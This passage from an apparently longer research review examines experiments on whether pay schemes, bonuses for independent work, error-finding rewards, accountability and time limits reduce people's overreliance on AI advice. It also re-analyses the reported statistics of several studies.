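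The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from pay, because feedback alone could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes and that the problems contained traps. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback without any change in pay more than halved the success of consistently wrong assistants. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group with pay only and another with feedback only.

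### Hotel reviews and fact-checking

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, reported that financial pressure led people to use AI advice more appropriately, but their figures offer little support for this. They adapted Schemmer and colleagues' task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, again with an AI that was wrong on about half the reviews. One group expected flat pay. The other was told it could earn a bonus of up to $2 on "high-stakes" reviews, minus 80 cents per mistake, and up to $1 on "low-stakes" reviews, minus 10 cents per mistake.

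In the first experiment, with 85 people, participants switched to right advice more often (a higher RAIR) on high-stakes reviews than under flat pay, so they underrelied less. They resisted wrong advice (measured by RSR) no better on high-stakes reviews than under flat pay, and worse on low-stakes ones. Haduong and Smith's statement that people resisted wrong advice better when stakes were higher compares high-stakes reviews with low-stakes ones, not with flat pay.

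The gain in RAIR is also doubtful. Its effect size was 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. A difference that small could hardly be significant among 85 people, which suggests that the test treated individual answers as independent. A second experiment tested 76 new people, who also saw highlighted words as an explanation. The RAIR gain was no longer significant, and RSR on low-stakes reviews was again lower than under flat pay.

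Accuracy was 48% or 49% in every group, which is about chance. If people cannot tell fake reviews from genuine ones however hard they try, a bonus can do little to help. The result therefore fits the prediction that pay helps only when effort can reveal the mistake.

A null result from Google DeepMind is harder to explain this way. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking whether AI-written sentences were true. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot had given real users, and specially trained raters determined which were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives an overall verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the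 valid runs agreed.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, and people did better without help. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because an organisation could let the AI decide the confident cases and send the rest to people. Separate groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, with warnings that it could be wrong, and another group worked unaided. Jain and colleagues measured overreliance as the loss of accuracy on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong.

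The researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. The bonus raised the accuracy of people working without AI advice from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, which was only just statistically significant. Their accuracy on all 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance.

People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict showed no such gain. On sentences the AI got wrong, they did worse than unaided people with or without the bonus. The published estimates imply that they got roughly 42% of these sentences right without the bonus and 40% with it, about 19 and 27 points below unaided people. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. The bonus slowed people by a similar amount whatever they saw, so those who saw the verdict apparently spent more time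 without finding more of the AI's mistakes.

However, the main groups in that round averaged only 72 people. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the experiment could have missed an improvement of five or six points among people who saw the verdict, which is about the size of the gain in the film studies. The bonus groups with AI assistance also worked a week after the others, which could have affected the comparison. Jain and colleagues' result is good evidence that doubling the pay did not eliminate overreliance, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

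### When pay makes people follow the AI more

Performance pay can also increase reliance. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with an algorithm's help. They compared fixed pay with pay for individual performance and with a tournament, which rewarded people for doing better than others. They found that both kinds of performance pay increased reliance on the algorithm.

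This contradicts older experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990). According to Greiner and colleagues, those experiments found that financial incentives undermined the benefits of algorithms, apparently because people put extra effort into their own unproductive work instead of relying on the algorithm. Such effort makes the results worse when the algorithm is more accurate than the person using it.

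In the basic effort model, accepting advice takes no effort, so a higher reward can only make working alone more attractive. The model therefore cannot explain why pay would increase reliance. One possible explanation is that people prefer their own judgement until it costs them money. Greiner and colleagues note that managers often hesitate to follow algorithms. Rewarded participants in Shaw and Nave's study also followed correct advice more often, although feedback may have caused that.

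Performance pay might therefore help an employer whose staff reject good advice, even if it does not reduce overreliance. However, the rise in average reliance does not show that people followed the algorithm in the right cases.

### Why the results conflict

Pay reduced overreliance in some experiments but not in others. This could be due to differences in how the researchers paid people, whether people could find the AI's mistakes by trying harder, and whether they saw its answer without asking for it.

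| Experiment | Payment | Could effort reveal the mistake? | AI's answer appeared | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Per answer | Yes | Automatically | Fell |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 and 3 | Per answer, with penalties | Sometimes | On request | Fell, judging by right answers |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | Per answer, with penalties | Sometimes | Automatically | Fell, judging by right answers |
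| Shaw and Nave, reasoning problems | Per answer, plus feedback | Yes | On request | Less wrong advice followed, but no smaller accuracy loss |
| Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | Deductions per mistake | Hardly | After a first answer | No improvement over flat pay |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | All or nothing | Often | Automatically | No improvement detected |

Only Jain and colleagues paid people an all-or-nothing bonus. Such a bonus gives people little reason to improve if they are far below the target. Someone who rates 36 sentences, the average in that round, needs 29 right answers to reach 80%.

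| Chance of being right on each sentence | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|
| 60% | under 1% |
| 65% | 3% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 80% | 57% |

The all-or-nothing bonus was a strong incentive for people near the target but a weak one for poor performers. Improving from 70% to 75% accuracy raises the chance of a bonus by about 18 percentage points, while improving from 60% to 65% raises it by less than three points. If the researchers had divided the same bonus equally among the 36 answers, a five-point improvement would always have been worth 5% of the bonus.

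The average unaided person was right on about two-thirds of the hardest sentences, so many people probably had a good reason to try harder, at least if they had some idea of their own accuracy. Someone who copied a fact-checker that was right 60% of the time would have had almost no chance of the bonus. The form of payment may have weakened the effect, but it does not easily explain why unaided people improved under the same rule while people who saw the verdict did not. Paying per answer does not always work either, as the hotel reviews show.

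The minimum of six sentences also meant that people could improve their chance of a bonus by stopping early, without being more accurate. A person who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six sentences right, but an 11% chance of reaching the target over 36 sentences. Fixing the number of cases in advance would prevent this.

**Whether effort could reveal the mistake** explains more of the pattern. People can retrace a route through a maze or rework a reasoning problem, and in both tasks rewarded people accepted less wrong advice. In the hotel-review task they could do little better than guess, and pay did not help them resist wrong advice. The film questions fall in between, because someone who cannot remember a uniform's colour will not work it out by thinking but may still doubt the AI or decline to answer.

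Fact-checking is the exception, because the bonus helped unaided people on the sentences that the AI got wrong. They could find some of the mistakes by working harder, but people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning apparently did not. Those people may have put their extra effort into reading the AI's argument more carefully instead of looking for evidence against it, but the experiment did not record what they did with the extra time.

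Paying people for correct answers can help even when the AI's advice appears automatically. Marcoccia and colleagues' last two studies come close to a direct test, because they differed mainly in whether people had to ask for the advice. Pay raised the share of right answers by 5.5 points when people had to ask and by 7.1 points when the advice appeared automatically. People who have to ask can respond to a bonus by not asking, but if that were the main way pay worked, it should have helped less when they didn't have to ask. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found an effect of pay with suggestions that were always visible.

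The explanation shown with the AI's verdict may matter more. Jain and colleagues gave people a reasoned case with quotations from real websites, which may have given the impression that the checking was already done. A group that saw only search results and quotations did not overrely, with or without the bonus. The film studies showed a sentence or two with no sources, which may have been easier to doubt. The experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and error rates. Only Greiner and colleagues, who compared individual and tournament pay, varied the form of payment while keeping everything else the same.

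### What the extra right answers cost

A bonus for every right answer also pays for answers that people would have got right anyway. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, when people had a chatbot, those who were rewarded got 63.3% of the problems right, compared with 49.6% for unrewarded people. Per hundred problems, the 20-cent reward cost $12.66 for 13.7 more right answers, or about 92 cents for each additional one. This estimate excludes the lottery and the cost of giving feedback, and it treats the whole improvement as an effect of pay, although feedback probably caused some of it.

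Penalties make a scheme cheaper because people who answer badly give money back. Under Marcoccia and colleagues' rule, the average participant with AI advice owed the researchers money. Few employers could fine staff this way. The film studies also do not show whether paying 10 cents for a right answer would have worked without the 10-cent penalty.

The employer also has to know which answers are right, as the researchers already did in every experiment here. For the fact-checking sentences, this took three trained raters per sentence, which is more work than the task itself. An employer could instead check a random sample and pay only for the right answers in it. Checking one answer in ten and paying $2 for each right one gives the same average reward as paying 20 cents for every right answer. In the effort model, a person who cares only about the average payoff would respond equally to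 both schemes, but none of these experiments tested whether real people do.

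## Choosing what to reward: independent work, error finding or accountability

An employer who pays for correct answers pays the same whether a person worked out the case or accepted an AI answer that happened to be right. The employer could have had the AI's answer without the person. The person helps mostly by correcting the AI's mistakes, so an employer might pay for those corrections or for the independent work that leads to them. An employer who cannot easily check which answers are right might instead require people to explain how they decided.

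### A bonus for independent work

Holstein and colleagues add a bonus to the effort model. Let *t* be the extra payment for solving a case correctly oneself. Working alone now earns an extra h × t on average, so a person accepts the AI's answer when

**a ≥ h + (h × t − e)/(g + b)**

The last term disappears when h × t = e, which gives

**t = e/h**

The bonus has to be larger than the effort because people receive it only when they are right. In the earlier example, a person is right 80% of the time, would give up 1p to avoid the effort and earns 6p per right answer. The correct bonus is 1/0.80, or 1.25p. The person then accepts any AI more accurate than they are and rejects any that is less accurate, which no increase in ordinary pay could achieve. A larger bonus causes the opposite problem:

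| Bonus for independent work | Least accurate AI the person accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| 1.25p | 80.0% |
| 2p | 90.0% |
| 3p | None, not even a perfect one |

The employer therefore needs to know both *e* and *h*, which vary between people and cases. Someone who is right only 40% of the time would need 2.5p for the same effort.

The employer also cannot see whether a person did the work, so the person can claim to have solved a case and enter the AI's answer with almost no effort. The bonus then adds to the reward for any right answer, and the person copies whenever a ≥ h − e/(g + t + b). With the 1.25p bonus, that threshold is about 66%, barely higher than with no bonus.

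### What the bonus changed

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images into 16 categories. The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. Each image appeared with the AI's answer and its confidence. People could accept that answer or choose a category themselves on another screen, which no longer showed the AI's answer.

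Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80. The targeted bonus applied only where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Plain pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p or nothing |
| Accepted the AI's answer without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
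| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the fixed bonus reduced it, with p-values below 0.001 for both. The reported effect sizes do not support these conclusions. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the spread among people. With 60 people in each group, the test statistic *t* should be about d × √(60/2), or 5.5 times *d*. A result is significant if *t* is at least about 2 in either direction. The targeted bonus had a *d* of 0.09, which implies a *t* of about 0.5, but the published value is 5.04. For the fixed bonus, *t* should be about −0.6, but the published value is −6.01.

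The error seems to come from the weighting. Holstein and colleagues weighted each person by n/(p(1 − p)), where *n* is the number of images finished and *p* is the share they got right, to give more influence to people with more reliable scores. Someone who finished 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109, so 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500. Treating that total as the number of observations gives roughly the published statistics, but each group contained only 60 people, who gave about 1,500 answers in total. With 60 people per group, the targeted bonus's one-point gain has a margin of error of about four points.

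The most promising result could also be due to chance. On images where people did better than the AI, accuracy was 49.9% with plain pay and 57.3% with the targeted bonus, but the corrected *t* is about 1.4.

The large falls in acceptance remain statistically significant, with *t* at about −8.7 for the fixed bonus and −7.3 for the targeted one. Their size is less certain, because the weighting gives more influence to people who almost always or almost never accept. Averaging the published rates for the three types of image gives acceptance of 48% in the comparison group, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one, so the true falls may be closer to 27 and 15 percentage points than to 37 and 31.

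| Accepted without an attempt | Plain pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

Acceptance of the AI's answers fell mostly on the wrong images, those where the AI did better than people. On these, it fell by 44 points with the fixed bonus and 21 with the targeted one. Accuracy did not drop, probably because many people who declined the AI's answer then entered it themselves. On images where people did better than the AI, acceptance fell by 9 points with the targeted bonus and by only 7 with the fixed one, a fall that could be due to chance.

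Some of those matching answers were honest, since anyone who solves an image correctly will agree with a correct AI. But participants wrote that they chose to solve images when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. The rise in matching answers under the fixed bonus still holds after the statistical check.

The fixed bonus was also too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it so that solving every image would earn as much as accepting every answer, assuming each image took 20 seconds to solve. People on this scheme averaged about 11 seconds per image. At that speed, someone who solved every image and got half of them right would earn about 81p, compared with 45p for accepting every answer.

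People with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental load than people with plain pay, and they finished fewer images than people with the fixed bonus. Both of these tests counted people correctly. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person for the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 for plain pay and 17.0 for the fixed bonus. These differences may be due to chance, but they give an employer no reason to expect the targeted bonus to produce more correct work in the same time.

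### Rewards for finding errors

Paying people for each AI error they find avoids paying for copied answers, but it can encourage false alarms. Suppose a person earns *r* for flagging a wrong answer and is fined *f* for flagging a right one. Flagging then makes money on average when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds *f*/(*r* + *f*). With no fine, it pays to flag everything, while a fine equal to the reward makes it pay to flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right.

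This scheme also has to offer a larger reward per error found when errors are rare. If the effort of each check is worth 1p to people, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the mistake, a reward of 2p is enough to make checking worthwhile when half the answers are wrong, but the reward has to be 20p when only 5% are wrong.

In *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Li and Fan paid people to identify and correct an algorithm's biased predictions. In their first experiment, this reduced bias relative to a control condition without reducing accuracy. Their second experiment compared the bonus for correcting bias with a reward for accuracy. The bonus's advantage depended on need for cognition, with larger reductions in bias among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Such a bonus may therefore do least for the people who most need it, since Shaw and Nave found more cognitive surrender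 among those low in need for cognition. Bias is also just one kind of mistake, and reducing it without improving accuracy does not necessarily mean that people accepted wrong advice less often.

Employers can also discourage error finding by accident. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more mistakes. In the effort model, the requirement works in the opposite way to the independent-work bonus, because it adds effort only to rejecting the AI's answer. Overall accuracy did not fall, however, because the group also rejected fewer correct figures.

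Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a 75p bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, which had no detectable effect. The bonus averaged only 7.5p per eligible person, on top of a £1.95 fee. Difficulty may have mattered more than motivation. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, so a payment per error would mostly reward finding the easy ones.

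### Pay schemes for prescribing

Some employers already reward something other than accuracy, such as how much treatment a doctor provides. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) gave 120 medical students 20 exam questions, each describing a patient and listing five medicines. Only one medicine was right, but students could choose two, and the researchers counted choosing two as overprescribing. Students answered alone, then saw GPT-4's recommendation and reasoning and could revise their answers.

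Forty students received a flat 3 yuan per question. Another 40 received 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 yuan for choosing two, right or wrong. The last 40 were paid for accuracy, with 6 yuan for choosing only the right medicine, 4.5 for the right one and a wrong one, 1.5 for one wrong medicine and nothing for two wrong.

| | Flat pay | More for two medicines | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
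| Chose two medicines, before advice | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| Chose two medicines, after advice | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |
| Chose only the right medicine, before advice | 41.1% | 24.3% | 48.3% |
| Chose only the right medicine, after advice | 64.3% | 45.3% | 69.1% |
| Changed their answer in line with the advice | 48.9% | 47.3% | 48.1% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that overprescribing fell by 62% with accuracy pay, compared with 34% with flat pay and 26% when prescribing two medicines paid more. In percentage points, the falls were 16, 8 and 15, respectively. The advantage of accuracy pay over flat pay was only marginally significant. The share of answers naming only the right medicine rose by 21 to 23 points under every scheme.

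Pay strongly affected how many medicines students prescribed but hardly affected how often they took the AI's advice. This fits the effort model, because students who answer before seeing the advice have already made the effort. However, the measure counts right and wrong advice together, so the study cannot show whether any scheme reduced overreliance.

### Accountability

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone else. This gives them more reason to avoid careless mistakes, even without a cash bonus. Before anyone knows the right answer, a supervisor can ask how they checked a case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether imposing it helps.

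The main positive result is more than 25 years old. According to *Check the box!*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reduced automation bias in a flight simulation by making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability gave people a reason to check the automated advice, which staff don't get from an employer who holds them accountable only for speed.

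Skitka, in *Automation*, found that students in one simulation of this type followed an average of 3.9 out of six wrong instructions from an automated aid, although they knew that the instruments contradicting it were always accurate. A glance at the right instrument would have revealed each mistake, so extra care could have prevented many of these errors. *Check the box!* describes related work in which adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias.

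By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* (1998) that holding professional pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Later analysis of the same data linked better performance to the pilots' own sense of accountability. This is weaker evidence that increasing accountability would help, because pilots who are careful anyway may also feel more accountable.

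*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13, too few to rule out a remaining difference.

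The 2023 hiring experiment in *Check the box!* is closer to current office work. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard with planted errors to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. One group read that the law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group reported feeling more responsible than the control group but did not check more. Another group did check more after reading that similar systems made errors and that they should check all relevant information.

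In the effort model, accountability acts like a larger penalty, which cannot correct a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy. The warning could correct that belief, which may explain why it worked better than accountability. But the warning also told people what to do, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Accountability can make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that it often increases effort and improves decisions, but that people may also choose what they expect their audience to prefer. Someone whose manager trusts the AI may find it easiest to defend agreeing with it.

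The preregistered experiment *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* varies people's trust in an AI forecasting tool separately from their accountability for its errors. It began in October 2025 and should finish in December 2027.

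## Giving people more time to decide

Giving someone "more time" can mean three things. The time allowed is the longest a person may take over a case. The time spent is how long they do take. Enforced time is the shortest they can take, for example because the button for the next case stays inactive for 25 seconds. An organisation can set the time allowed and the enforced time, but people can check the AI's advice only during the time they spend.

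Time limits also vary in strictness. Some cut people off or count a late answer as wrong, while others only display a timer.

### Why a longer limit need not mean more checking

People often use less time than they have. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a later and larger version of their hotel-review study, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge 24 reviews each. On a third of the reviews, people earned the 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 30 seconds on average without a limit, so the average person had no need to speed up, but with the limit they took only 20.

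Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, saw the same behaviour on logic puzzles. Participants played doctors and used a list of rules to choose the best medicine for each sick alien. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw a timer throughout a 20-minute session and others never saw one. The timer counted down the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but when it ran out it only turned red and counted into negative numbers.

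| Task | Limit | Average time with limit | Average time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Puzzles without AI | 60 seconds recommended | 44 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Puzzles with the AI's answer shown first | 60 seconds recommended | 41 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Puzzles with the person answering first | 60 seconds recommended, plus 20 to revise | 55 seconds | 79 seconds |

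On average, people finished well within every time limit. A longer limit might still have slowed them a little, because a timer also suggests how fast to work.

Both explanations of overreliance predict this, because people stop thinking either when more thought no longer seems worth the effort or when they have accepted the AI's answer out of habit.

### Why slower answers are not always better

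People take longer on hard cases and also make more mistakes on them, so long answering times can go with poor answers. In a study of clinical annotation cited by Swaroop and colleagues, Levy and colleagues found that people spent more time on items where the AI was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on items where it was right. People may also spend the time rereading the AI's argument, or hesitating between two answers without learning anything new.

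In Haduong and Smith's experiment, people who stood to lose 80 cents for each mistake spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The bonus in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study also slowed people who saw the AI's verdict, without detectably improving their answers.

Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied more on AI also tended to answer faster. (They report correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 with p-values below 0.001, which is impossible with about 140 people, so these numbers are probably regression slopes.) This does not show that extra time reduces overreliance. Careful people may be both slower and harder to mislead, in which case slowing down a careless person would not make them careful. Researchers have to assign time at random to find out whether it helps.

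### Short limits with the AI's answer on screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave people more time so they could test an idea about anchoring on the AI's answer. The idea is that people start from that answer and move away from it as they find reasons to, but stop too soon because this takes effort and time. With more time, they should move further from the AI's answer.

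The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether a student had passed a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. Each person then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on screen, nine at each of four time limits: 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds. The researchers deliberately made eight of the predictions wrong by reversing correct ones for students whose results were moderately hard to predict.

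People accepted 52% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. For the other 28 students, they rejected the AI's prediction about 10% of the time at every time limit. The AI was right about 21 of those 28, so the extra time does not seem to have made people reject correct advice much more often.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, or 1.5 to 27 points for the extra 15 seconds.

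The experiment also made people wait until the time ran out before moving to the next student, so they gained nothing by answering early. Even so, only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available. People who could move on early might have used less of it.

It is also unclear whether the extra time helped people catch the AI's own mistakes. The researchers left the AI's predictions unchanged for 28 students, and seven of those predictions were wrong. If people had rejected those seven 19 percentage points more often, as they did with the planted errors, the rejection rate across all 28 would have risen by about five points, but it stayed close to 10%. Planted errors may be easier to notice because they are about students the AI would normally get right.

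In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, which had no planted errors of this kind, the AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. People scored one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

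| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| AI's answer shown first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Person answers first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

The timer clearly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's answer first. The smaller rise among people who answered before seeing the AI's answer could be due to chance. The study measured only score, time and overreliance, which do not show how often people accepted the best recommendations.

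The timer lowered the average score by 15 points for people working alone, but by only three for people with AI advice. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the average score by about 11 points without the timer and 23 points with it. People with the timer overrelied on the AI more, but they also had more reason to rely on it. On average, they worked through puzzles nearly twice as fast as people without a timer.

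In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timer. When the AI's answer came first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who began without the timer worked slowly at first, sped up when it was introduced, and kept the faster pace after it was removed. The experiment lasted only 20 minutes, but it suggests that people may keep hurrying for a while after a deadline is lifted.

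### Extra time for the cases where the AI is unsure

Extra time is wasted on cases where people should accept the AI's answer. Rastogi and colleagues therefore worked out how best to divide a fixed total time among cases. They assumed that extra time raises accuracy when the AI is unsure and lowers it when the AI is confident. If so, the best plan is to give the confident cases the shortest acceptable time and the unsure cases all the rest. For example, with equal numbers of each and an average of 17.5 seconds per case, confident predictions could get 10 seconds each and unsure ones 25.

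They tried this plan on 479 people, again with predictions about students. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so people had information that it lacked. Its high-confidence predictions were right 70% of the time and, by subtraction, its low-confidence predictions were right 50% of the time. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled as low or high.

| Group | Time per student | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong | Right overall |
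|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Equal time | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More time when the AI was unsure, plus a label | 10 or 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

The only possible answers were pass and fail, so the third column also gives the share of wrong advice that people rejected. People who had 25 seconds for these students rejected 37.5% of it, compared with 36.4% for those who had 17.5 seconds. Based on the first experiment, the expected gain was about seven or eight points. The figure rose to 43.8% when the label was added, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so the label may have caused the improvement on its own.

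Lack of time cannot have been the main problem here. With the same 25 seconds, people working alone got 61.8% of these cases right, 24 percentage points more than people who saw the AI's prediction without a label. Adding the label closed only about a quarter of that gap.

The short limit did not work as planned either. When the AI was confident, people with 10 seconds accepted its prediction 84% of the time, compared with 88% for people with 17.5 seconds. Accepting fewer of these predictions made the 10-second group miss some right answers. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the plan made people distrust the AI, because they got more time only when a prediction was doubtful and may have concluded that the AI was worse than it was.

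### Haste can also make people ignore the AI

When people answer before they see the advice, having less time to weigh it may make them follow it less often. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately varied the time people had to form a first answer and to weigh the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion, but the effect of time for the first answer depended on the task.

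One explanation is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. They may stick with the AI's answer if they see it first, or with their own if they gave it before seeing the advice and have no time to reconsider. Giving people who answered first more time after the advice could therefore reduce underreliance. But following the AI more often improves their decisions only if the additional advice they follow is mostly right.

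Haduong and Smith's results do not fit this explanation well, because their participants also answered first. Among those who saw a chatbot-written reason for the AI's verdict, the 30-second limit significantly lowered both RAIR (how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice) and RSR (how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice). Hurrying therefore increased both underreliance and overreliance in this group. Two participants said they had relied heavily or entirely on the AI during the timed reviews. However, the task is a poor test of what careful thought can achieve, because unaided people are right only about 55% of the time.

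### A 30-second limit on reasoning problems

Shaw and Nave tested a time limit in their second experiment, which used the same kind of reasoning problems and optional chatbot as their pay study. Of the 485 participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown on each problem and 257 had no limit. Late answers counted as wrong.

The last two rows of the table cover the 315 people who consulted the chatbot on at least two problems, here called frequent users.

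| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed right advice after asking | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after asking | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users' right answers when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

After asking for advice, people overrode wrong advice 25.4% of the time without a time limit and 27.7% of the time with one, so unlimited time did not make them noticeably better at rejecting it. People followed right advice less often under the limit. This change was larger than the change for wrong advice, but the difference between the two changes could be due to chance.

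Missed deadlines make these rates harder to interpret. If Shaw and Nave counted people who asked the chatbot and then ran out of time as not following its advice, the time limit would lower both rates automatically, which could hide a rise in overreliance. For example, if 10% of these answers came too late, people who answered in time would have followed wrong advice about 80% of the time.

When the chatbot was right, frequent users with the time limit got 71.3% of problems right, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. Relative to unaided accuracy under the same conditions, a correct chatbot raised frequent users' accuracy by about 39 percentage points with the limit and 33 without it. A wrong chatbot lowered it by about 21 points with the limit and 27 without it. The loss was smaller with the limit because people in a hurry got fewer problems right on their own.

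These gains and losses are the differences between frequent users' accuracy and everyone's unaided accuracy. Frequent users trusted AI more and had a lower need for cognition, so their own unaided accuracy may also have differed from everyone's.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Few experiments on time limits have used professionals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, over half with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

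The professionals changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one that agreed with the AI's in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Each rate is about 7% of all estimates, not just those where the AI was wrong, so it cannot be compared with the acceptance rates above. Across both conditions, correct advice from the AI led the professionals to correct 29 of their own mistakes.

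Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe. The wrong estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 errors, and they varied widely in size, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the countdown increased the AI's influence. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), average reliance rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. Relying more on the AI was not necessarily a mistake, because with the countdown, estimates were off by 12.2 points on average when people had the AI, compared with 15.3 points when they worked alone.

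The researchers acknowledge that pathologists usually hurry because many cases are waiting, not because a clock is counting down. In earlier research, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less.

### Does extra time help, or does haste harm?

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that severe time pressure can make people accept more wrong advice, mainly when the AI's answer is already on screen. Rastogi and colleagues chose limits of 10 to 25 seconds because a trial run suggested that people needed at least 10 seconds and that 25 were enough, so they did not test what happens when people have time to spare. Cao and colleagues also compared shorter and longer limits, but people followed the AI more often when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The experiments with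 hotel reviews, puzzles, reasoning problems and tissue images compared a time limit with no limit.

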